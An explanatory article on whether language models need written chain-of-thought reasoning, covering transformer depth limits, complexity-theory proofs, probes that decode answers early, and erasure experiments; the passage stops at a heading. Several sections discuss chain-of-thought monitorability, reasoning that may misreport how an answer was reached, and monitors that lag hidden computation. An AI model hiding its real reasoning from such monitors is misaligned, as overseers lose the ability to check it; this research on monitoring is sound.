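# Whether language models need written reasoning when their hidden states already encode the answer

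## What does it mean for an answer to be there before the reasoning?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT), and its tokens the reasoning tokens. Chain of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique, when asking a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to simple logic and mathematics problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such text without being asked to, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

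Researchers disagree about whether language models need their written reasoning. As a model runs, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can often use these to predict the final answer before the model has written the steps that seem to lead to it. Yet models often fail when someone deletes or falsifies those steps.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) studied in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, has 36. The network first turns each token of its input into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn then updates the vector at every position. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms the result at each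 position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state.

Each attention block contains several "heads" that work in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each head as a retrieval device that determines what information to look for and which positions contain it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token from these probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains this procedure in detail. One run from the input to a new token is called a forward pass.

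Within a forward pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward along the text. A hidden state at layer 20 can draw on the layer-19 states at its own position and every earlier one, but never on the output of layer 21. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can therefore pass through at most as many layers as the network has. A longer input adds computation within each layer but does not add layers. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and a single forward pass has a fixed limit on it.

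Writing tokens gets around this limit. Once the model chooses a token, the software appends it to the input and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this loop in *State over Tokens* as S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)), where S(k) is the token sequence after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The new token enters at the bottom of the network, so all 36 layers can work on whatever it encodes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a transformer has no other route from its later layers back to its earlier ones. With 100 reasoning tokens, a calculation can run through about 3,600 layers in sequence instead of 36.

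Suppose a 36-layer model works out an intermediate number at layer 30. Later positions can use that hidden state only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves six layers for the rest of the problem. If the model writes the number down, later positions can use it from the first layer. Writing it down loses detail, however, because a token is a single choice from a vocabulary and, as *Supervised Chain of Thought* (2024) notes, carries only part of what the hidden state contained.

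When a model generates a token, attention draws on the hidden states the network computed over all the earlier tokens, including those of its own written reasoning. In practice the software caches vectors derived from those states, called keys and values, and each new token requires access to the whole cache, as *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) describes. Levy and colleagues stress that the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Deleting a line of reasoning removes the hidden states as well as the words, because the network needs the words to recompute them. Those states may contain results that are not stated in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites evidence that the states over a chain of reasoning can yield the correct answer even when the chain ends in a wrong one.

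### A small example, and the tools for studying it

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in a paper first circulated as *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, studied whether a model settles its answer before or after the CoT begins. One of their problems asks for A, given A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2, in that order. A depends on B, and B depends on C, which is defined last. A model that reasons in writing might produce "C = 3, B = 5, A = 6". A hidden state can draw only on tokens up to its own position, so none before the last equation can contain 6 as a calculated result, because the numbers that determine C have not yet appeared. If the model has the answer before it starts to write, it must have computed it in the few positions between the last equation and the first reasoning token.

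A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, here usually the final answer, from hidden states. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) built one from the states at the colon of "Let's think step by step:". It averaged the states separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and scored new questions by how closely their states lined up with it. An answer is decodable if a stated kind of probe, at a stated position, predicts it better than a stated baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. An answer can be decodable even if the model hasn't computed it. The 6 in the example can be calculated from numbers in the question, and Shalev Merin (2026) warns in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* that a successful probe may be picking up the inputs.

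Other methods change the text. Ablation removes reasoning tokens or replaces them with filler, such as a row of dots. Corruption replaces reasoning steps with wrong or unrelated ones. If an experimenter changes "C = 3" to "C = 4" and the model continues "B = 6, A = 7", it has used the written value. If it still concludes "A = 6", it got that answer from another source, which could be an answer already present in its hidden states or a fresh calculation from the question.

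Researchers can also ask the model for its answer early. A direct answer is one the model must give without writing any reasoning, and a forced answer is one it gives when the experimenter cuts its reasoning off partway. An answer can therefore be "there" because a probe can predict it or because the model can already produce it, and either can be true without the other.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

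Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model. On a multiple-choice test made up largely of factual recall questions, stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% and taking the probe's answer saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. A study by He and colleagues tested open reasoning models on sets of mathematics problems, erasing the whole chain of reasoning before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

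These results tend to support opposite views of what the written reasoning is for, but they do not directly contradict each other. The tasks differ, and the probe on DeepSeek-R1 still had access to about a fifth of the reasoning on average.

### Two accounts and the ground between them

On the computational account, the written tokens carry out or carry forward steps that the model needs to reach its answer. On the representational account, the hidden states already hold the answer and the written tokens only express it. Li and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "CoT-as-computation" and "CoT-as-rationalisation". "Rationalisation" also suggests that the text may misreport how the model got its answer, which the representational account leaves open.

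The contrast is not sharp, because every token is computed from a hidden state. Even if the model does all its arithmetic in writing, the 5 in "B = 5" must be present inside the network just before the model writes it. The accounts differ on how long before writing a result the model has it in its hidden states, and on whether writing it down affects what follows.

An intermediate possibility is that the tokens serve as external memory for results that the model computes internally. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add only one word in each interval. The person does most of the work mentally and the board records little of it, but without the board the work would be lost. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, liken reasoning tokens to program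 variables, which store values for later steps to look up. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a possible mechanism for this lookup, "iteration heads", which are attention heads that, in a counting task, attend to the token "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". It also reports that models often run several pathways in parallel during a CoT, so the written record may not be the only route to the answer.

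Another possibility is that the tokens provide extra computation regardless of their content. Every additional token, even a dot, adds a position with its own hidden state at each layer, and the network can use these states for calculation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that meaningless filler tokens help because they give the model room for intermediate results. If the filler is known in advance, the network can process all of it in one forward pass, so it gains working space but no serial depth.

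One chain may combine several of these roles. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) says that generated tokens may provide both further computing steps and a lasting record, but that later computation may not use them. The table shows each possibility separately for the example and lists the values that the hidden states should contain at each point.

| Point in the text | Representational account | Computational account | External memory | Extra computing time |
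|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 6, perhaps with 3 and 5 | The equations only | 3, not yet 6 | The equations, perhaps 3 |
| After "C = 3" | 6, as before | 3 | 3, and 5 ahead of its being written | More results, depending on the number of tokens |
| After "B = 5" | 6, as before | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5, and 6 ahead of its being written | More results, up to 6 |
| After "A = 6" | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

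The last row cannot distinguish between the accounts, because by then a probe can pick up the 6 from the written token. Probing alone also cannot easily distinguish external memory from extra computing time, because results build up as the text grows in both cases. Ablation can distinguish them by replacing "C = 3, B = 5" with six or seven dots. The model should do as well with the dots as with the real steps if the tokens only provide computing time, but worse if later steps depend on the stored values.

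### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that a model needs its CoT sometimes means that no model with its architecture could do the task without the tokens. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, base this claim on the largest number of serial steps a network can complete without passing through a readable intermediate step. A task that requires more serial steps than this must be done partly in text, however the model was trained. A long problem may still need few serial steps. For example, a network can add 1,000 numbers in about ten rounds by summing them in pairs, then summing the results in pairs, and so on. The three additions in the example are too few for the limit to matter, because a transformer with enough layers could do them in one pass.

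A more modest claim is that this model cannot do this task without the tokens. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count the CoT as necessary for an answer if the model's probability of giving that answer directly is below 0.01. This test works only where lucky guesses are rare. In the example, a model that picked a digit at random would say "6" a tenth of the time, so its CoT would not count as necessary even if it needed the written steps to work out the answer. Further training can also change whether the CoT is necessary in this sense. The test applies to the chain as a whole, so a necessary chain can include steps the model doesn't need to write. Bürger and colleagues imagine a medical model that has to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units but can take the patient's age into account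 in a single forward pass. Likewise, a model might need to write "B = 5" but not "C = 3".

The narrowest claim is that the model relied on the written tokens to reach its answer in one particular run. A model that could have answered directly may still work the problem out in writing, so Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. Claims about single runs are the hardest to establish. Comparing many runs with and without a CoT gives a difference in rates but does not identify which runs depended on the text. Bürger and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask whether a detail in the prompt influenced an answer, so they draw conclusions only about distributions of responses.

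These claims imply one another in only one direction. If no transformer could do a task without writing, then this model cannot, and any run in which it succeeds other than by luck has depended on the tokens it wrote. But a model that took B from a written "C = 3" in one run might still have succeeded without that step. If it does fail without the step, the cause may be too few layers or the wrong training rather than a limit shared by all transformers.

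## What can a transformer compute before it writes anything?

Showing that no transformer could do a task without writing requires a proof, because even if every existing model fails, a better-trained one might succeed. The available proofs come from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require. They treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine some inputs into one output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can operate at the same time, so depth determines how long a calculation takes even with unlimited parallel hardware.

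In these terms, a longer input makes the circuit wider but hardly any deeper, and the model gains depth only by writing tokens.

### What fits in a circuit of fixed depth

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier result that one forward pass can solve only problems in the class TC0. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and all but NOT can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. This lets a circuit count in a fixed number of steps, so TC0 includes adding n numbers, multiplication, division and sorting.

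A forward pass fits in TC0 because each layer mostly computes weighted sums. TC0 circuits can compute these in fixed depth, and the total depth stays fixed because the number of layers is fixed. The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows with log n, which is enough to count positions. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept the precision constant, as real hardware does, and found that a forward pass then falls in AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

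Tracking objects as they change places is probably beyond TC0. Suppose five objects stand in the order ABCDE. Instruction X swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and in places 3 and 4. Instruction Y swaps those in places 2 and 3, and in places 4 and 5. Given the sequence X, Y, X, a model that reasons in writing could write BADCE, then BDAEC, then DBEAC. Each entry depends only on the previous one and one instruction, so a single pass can easily produce it. A model that answers directly has to combine all the instructions in one pass. It cannot just count how often each instruction occurs, because X then Y gives BDAEC while Y then X gives CAEBD. By contrast, finding where a 60-position dial ends up after a series of turns is a TC0 problem, because only the total matters.

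A circuit can merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until one instruction remains. The number of rounds therefore grows only with log n. This places the problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth that grows with log n. Barrington's theorem implies that if fixed-depth circuits could track five objects through any series of rearrangements, they could solve every problem in NC1. Complexity theorists widely believe that they cannot, but no one has proved that TC0 ≠ NC1.

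### What longer chains add

Both papers ask how the power of a transformer grows with the number of reasoning tokens it may write.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | Merrill and Sabharwal (precision grows with log n) | Li and colleagues (constant precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n | Still only problems in AC0 |
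| Proportional to n | All regular languages, possibly more | All problems with circuits of about n gates, including all regular languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | All problems with circuits of polynomial size |

Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. The object-tracking problem fits this definition because five objects have only 120 possible orders. A transformer can therefore solve it with a chain of thought about as long as the input.

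Very short chains add little. If the model can write only about log n tokens, the number of possible chains is at most polynomial in n. Li and colleagues point out that a wide, shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one consistent with the model's own choices. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

To show what long chains can do, Li and colleagues build a transformer that simulates any given circuit by writing the value of one gate per token. Attention looks up the gate's two inputs, which are already in the text, and the feed-forward block computes its output. Once written, this output re-enters the model at the first layer, so every layer is available again for computing the next gate. Merrill and Sabharwal use each token to carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

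These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. They are also somewhat idealised, since Merrill and Sabharwal assume slightly non-standard attention and normalisation, and Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on such problems. On sequences of rearrangements of five objects, models without a chain mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the same as guessing one number out of five. Models with a chain solved the task even when they had few layers. A chain also gives a model more correct intermediate results to learn from, so the researchers trained another group of models to predict those results at each position without feeding them back in. These models did worse than models with a chain, which suggests that the benefit came from reusing the written results and not just from the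 extra training signal.

### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues ask what a transformer that someone has already trained can do at test time without the content of its chain. Their central quantity is the "ceiling" of a task, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. For a depth of at most d and a size of at most nˢ gates, they define it as

shallowₙ(d, s) = the largest value of Pr[C(x) = y(x)] over all such circuits C,

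where x is a random input of length n, y(x) is the right answer, and the circuit may use random bits. The definition fixes d and s in advance because, at any single input length, a large enough circuit could simply store every answer in a table.

A transformer that runs a constant number of times is itself a shallow circuit, since a fixed number of fixed-depth circuits placed end to end still has fixed depth. The ceiling therefore limits the accuracy of any procedure of this kind. The researchers distinguish three degrees of seriality:

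- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right. A model may still do very well on it without a chain. If almost every input contained at most three instructions that moved anything, a shallow circuit could find those three and combine them.
- A task is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of long inputs. Tracking five objects through random rearrangements is an example, given the assumption about NC1. A shallow circuit can count the instructions that amount to an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 final orders. The ceiling is then 1/60, twice the guessing rate.
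- A task is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long inputs. This holds, under the same assumption, if every instruction is a random member of A5, the group of 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. Counting swaps is then no help, and the ceiling is the guessing rate of 1/60.

The argument for A5 turns a circuit that does slightly better than guessing into a perfect one. Any sequence of instructions can be made to look random by inserting a random rearrangement and its inverse between neighbouring instructions. If a shallow circuit beat guessing on random sequences, one could randomize a given sequence many times, run the circuit on all the copies in parallel, undo the randomization and combine the answers. This would give a shallow circuit that solves every sequence, contradicting the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. He et al. use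 a slightly stronger form of this assumption, under which shallow circuits fail at all sufficiently large input lengths, not just at infinitely many. At constant precision they need no unproved assumption, because shallow circuits without majority gates provably do barely better than guessing at telling whether a count is odd or even.

Three theorems follow for every transformer, however it was trained. Under the *Necessity* theorem, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling once the chain is erased, meaning replaced with anything that does not depend on its content, such as filler, random tokens or a restatement of the question. The model may have run thousands of passes to write the original chain, but the final answer no longer depends on them. A shallow circuit can produce the replacement, and the model then computes the answer from the question and the replacement in one forward pass. Erasing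 the chain therefore lowers accuracy by at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling.

The same reasoning applies to linear probes. The hidden states at the end of a question come from a single forward pass, and a linear probe adds only a weighted sum. The pass and the probe together form a shallow circuit, so on long enough A5 problems, no linear probe can predict the answer better than chance before the model starts to write.

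The *Depth* theorem states that if a model's accuracy is above the ceiling, no shallow circuit can write its chains, even approximately. The proof replaces the model's chain with a shallow imitation. This counts as erasing the chain, so accuracy falls to the ceiling or below. But swapping one set of chains for another can change accuracy by no more than the distance between their probability distributions, measured from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. A model that scores 0.90 on long A5 problems must therefore write chains at a distance of about 0.88 or more from any shallow imitation. Its tokens have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. How fast that number must grow is an open question, though He and colleagues conjecture that chains for A5 must be nearly as long as the input.

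The *Locality* theorem applies to the finished chain. One forward pass turns the chain into the answer, so a shallow circuit given the question and the chain must be able to get the answer at least as often as the model does. Any work that needs more than fixed depth is therefore done by the time the chain ends. The theorem does not determine when, so a model could reach its answer halfway through and use the rest of the chain to check it.

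### Erasing, cutting and shuffling chains

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on A5 sequences of up to 128 instructions. Models that wrote out the running result after each instruction had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length. When the researchers replaced this chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019, close to the 0.017 expected from guessing. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also depended on their chains, scoring 0.71 to 0.80 with them and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

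The researchers trained other models to answer in one pass, giving them the correct running result as a target at every position. Models with two layers could follow about the first 8 instructions, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled that number, but every model failed beyond some length. Four-layer models did no better than guessing when their chains recorded only every second running result, or fewer.

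On mathematics problems, they tested three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They let each model write its chain, edited the chain, and then forced an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, filler lowered the four models' accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60. On two years of the AIME, a harder American competition, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 0.82 and 0.69. Larger models retained more accuracy on MATH-500 after erasure, up to 0.33, but they lost about as much as the smaller models did.

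Cutting the chain short had a more gradual effect. With the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain, Qwen3-32B scored 0.133, 0.333 and 0.600 on the 2024 AIME. The retained text already contained the correct answer for 0.158, 0.383 and 0.683 of the problems. The model seems to have rarely answered correctly before writing the answer in its chain, but these are overall rates, and the problems it solved may not be the ones whose retained text contained the answer.

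Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 for any of the four models. A sentence that states the answer stays intact when sentences are shuffled, so this result does not show that the order of the reasoning was unimportant while the model was writing it. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the whole chain. Accuracy on the AIME fell to zero, even though the answer string remained in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

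He et al. attribute the effect of shuffling the tokens to the serial work of putting them back in order, but their own theory does not support such a firm conclusion. They construct two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. One takes the most frequent token in the chain as its answer, so shuffling has no effect on it. The other first checks that the chain has the usual form, and its accuracy on shuffled chains falls to about chance. A drop after shuffling or cutting may therefore reflect only how the model reads unfamiliar text. Only drops caused by erasing reveal something about the chain. High accuracy after any of these edits shows that the answer was available from what remained.

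### Is depth the reason for the losses?

Even a drop after erasing may have little to do with depth, because a model can fall far below the ceiling. He and colleagues repeated their small-model experiments with two other groups of 60 elements, one of them the 60-position dial. A shallow circuit can find the exact answer for both groups, so the ceiling is 1. Models trained to write a chain fell to the guessing rate on these groups too when the chain was erased. Their answers depended on the steps they had learned to write, although a one-pass method exists.

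The large models behaved the same way. The researchers described the A5 problem to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations that leaves an object in one of 60 orientations, and included a table of what each rotation does. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 with its chain of thought and 0.01 with filler. On the 60-position dial, it scored 0.60 with its chain of thought and 0.01 with filler. The researchers had expected filler to cause almost no loss on the easier groups, and report that they were wrong.

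A four-layer transformer trained for the purpose could follow about 30 rotations, so too little depth is probably not why Qwen3-32B failed on four. The comparison is not exact, because Qwen3-32B had to look up each rotation in the prompt, while the small model had learned the group during training. Still, lack of practice at answering directly seems a better explanation than a limit that applies to all transformers. The researchers' test of counting marked items in a text also supports this explanation. Filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by only 0.02 on the shortest texts but by 0.80 on longer ones, although counting is a TC0 problem.

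Nobody knows how many MATH-500 and AIME problems a transformer could solve in one pass. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, whereas these benchmarks consist of short questions with fixed answers, and a large enough network might solve some or all of them in one pass. He and colleagues interpret the accuracy that remains after erasure as the share of problems a model can solve without serial computation. That accuracy is better seen as a minimum for what one pass can do, because a model trained to reason at length before answering may never have learned to use its depth to answer directly.

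Recent models can do much more without written reasoning than researchers expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought (CoT) at probably 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it can directly answer about half of the questions that take people that long. In an earlier study using data up to April 2026, the same researchers' median forecast was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

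### Measuring opaque serial depth

Researchers can also estimate the depth of a particular network without analyzing what happens as its inputs grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind break the network into operations on at most two numbers. Its opaque serial depth is the longest chain of these operations between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is a readable point, so the longest chain spans a single forward pass.

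The depth of Google's open Gemma 3 models, calculated this way, is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. Each step is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, so a depth of 11,662 does not mean the model can carry out thousands of steps of reasoning.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

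depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of each hidden state, S the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 36 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880. Doubling the length of the text adds only 36 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no open model with a readable CoT above 17,000, and only slow growth over recent years. Developers have instead gained serial computation by having models write more.

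Other designs could quickly change how much depth a transformer has before it writes anything. A looped transformer, which repeats its layers k times before each token, has k times the depth. A model that feeds its hidden states back into its first layer instead of writing tokens adds the depth of a full pass at every step, so 1,000 such steps give 1,000 times the depth.

The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text and refines it over many rounds, passing draft tokens and vectors from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives its depth as 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if these intermediate drafts and vectors are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. Sheffield and colleagues propose counting intermediate outputs as readable if the model first learned to produce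 them by imitating material people can understand, such as text or code, and if later training neither added new symbols nor made the outputs stand for something else. Under this rule, they count DiffusionGemma's vectors as unreadable.

Opaque serial depth measures what an architecture allows, and researchers can calculate it before training starts. It doesn't measure how much of that depth a trained model uses. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without a CoT, Astra does much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of look-ups. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which may account for part of the improvement.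 Training that makes better use of the same layers could also contribute, and there isn't enough published information to tell how much each factor matters.

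## How early can the answer be read from the hidden states?

The theorems on serial depth rule out an early answer only for certain problems, such as long sequences of random rearrangements. For most questions people ask language models, the theory allows the answer to be decodable before the first reasoning token. Researchers have therefore measured when it becomes decodable, and their results range from while the model is still reading the question to one step before the end of the chain.

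Part of this range arises because the probes predict different things. A probe may predict the answer the model will eventually give, the correct answer, whether the model will be right, or an intermediate value in a calculation. Suppose a model is about to answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A probe for the eventual answer should predict Sydney, a probe for the correct answer should predict Canberra, and a probe for whether the model will be right should predict that it will be wrong. That last probe could succeed just by detecting that the model often gets this kind of question wrong.

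### Recall questions and science questions

Boppana and colleagues predicted the eventual answers of two models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

Their main tool was an attention probe, which combines the hidden states at one layer from every position so far. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, give the formula for this type of probe. For hidden states h₁ to h_N it amounts to

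z = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ), and score = Wz + b.

Training sets q, W and b. The vector q determines how much weight each position receives, and W and b convert the weighted average z into a score, or into one score per option for a multiple-choice question. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on randomly chosen beginnings of responses so that a probe would work at any point in the reasoning.

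They compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the reasoning so far and judged which option the model writing it was leaning towards.

On MMLU, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the eventual answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. An identical probe trained on random labels scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

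The researchers measured this contrast by calculating how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning, then taking the average difference in that rate between the monitor and each of the other two methods.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
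| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap is large on MMLU because the monitor is still improving when the probe is already accurate. A gap near zero means that the text and the hidden states become informative at the same rate, though one may be more informative than the other throughout. At the start of the reasoning, the probe, the forced answer or both matched DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer on about 60% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Two methods that each matched it 25% of the time by chance would cover at most 50% of the questions, so some information was available early even on this test.

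The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond is about half its gap on MMLU. Its responses have fewer steps, which makes the slopes harder to estimate. Probes trained on MMLU and applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond averaged 68% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 51% for GPT-OSS. The monitor may lag partly because it was instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" when in doubt.

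Linear probes that used the hidden state at a single token reached only 32% on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token, so a probe has to gather it from several positions. But they chose the training settings for the attention probe and reused them for the linear probes. The attention probe itself fell to 25% when it learned too slowly, so the linear probes might have scored higher with settings chosen for them.

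Probes could decode the answer earlier in larger models. The researchers repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. This may be because larger models can recall more of the answers without working them out. However, the four smaller models differ from DeepSeek-R1 in more than size, because they are versions of another model, Qwen2.5.

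In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, but the probe did not. The researchers suggest that cutting the reasoning short puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and that it may then give an answer that looks plausible at that point instead of the one it would have reached.

### Does "wait" mean that the model is unsure?

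Reasoning models often signal a change of course by writing "wait" or "let me reconsider". These signals would be a poor guide to a model's uncertainty if they were just as common when the probe was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence never fell below 90% in 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1. Those responses contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This roughly twofold difference is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

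Individual points where a model reconsidered did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as at other times. The pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and changing the window size or the threshold for a shift substantially changed the results.

How early the probe can predict the answer varies by question. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe had assigned over 90% confidence to one of them from the start. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the option that fits Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

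### Arithmetic in several steps

Multi-step arithmetic gives nearly the opposite result. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) is a later version of the paper that the example with A, B and C came from. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, position and layer to predict the variable's value. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no equations shared between the two sets. Most of the models solved almost every problem.

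For Qwen2.5-7B on problems of the form A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, the best probes performed as follows.

| Variable | Before the chain | During the chain | Equation where accuracy first passed 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50.6% | 100% | "C = 3" |
| B | 22.6% | 100% | "B = 5" |
| A (the answer) | 18.1% | 100% | "A = 6" |

The model had partly worked out C, which takes one addition, before it began to write. The 18% accuracy for A is probably no better than always guessing the most common digit. On a two-step version of the problem, the probes for five of the nine models tested had exactly the same 17.8% accuracy for A before the chain, which would be unlikely if they were finding real information. During the chain, each value became decodable only a few tokens before the model wrote it.

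The model also seems to have calculated only the values it needed. In some problems, one variable did not affect the answer, which the model could infer from the worked examples in its prompt. Probes for this variable never exceeded 44% accuracy, although calculating it took only one addition.

These results describe what the models do when prompted to write out their steps. When Kudo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B worked examples without steps, it solved 78% of the two-step problems without writing any. The best probe for the answer reached 41% accuracy before the output began, compared with 18% when the examples included full steps. So the model could do much of this arithmetic without writing, but apparently did less of it in advance when it was going to write the steps.

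The researchers used activation patching to test which hidden states the answer depended on. They ran the model on one problem and replaced some of its hidden states with those from another problem, four layers and one equation at a time. They kept the text before the target token fixed and checked whether the model produced the other problem's value. Replacing states within the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but replacing states in the question had little effect.

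The influence was also short-range. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", the states at the preceding "B = 5" had a strong effect, but those at the earlier "B = 2 + 3" did not. This suggests that the model reused the result it had just written instead of calculating it again. Because the researchers held the text fixed, the experiment doesn't show how much the states in the question affect which steps the model writes. Kudo and colleagues treat that as a separate issue.

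### One method on twelve tasks

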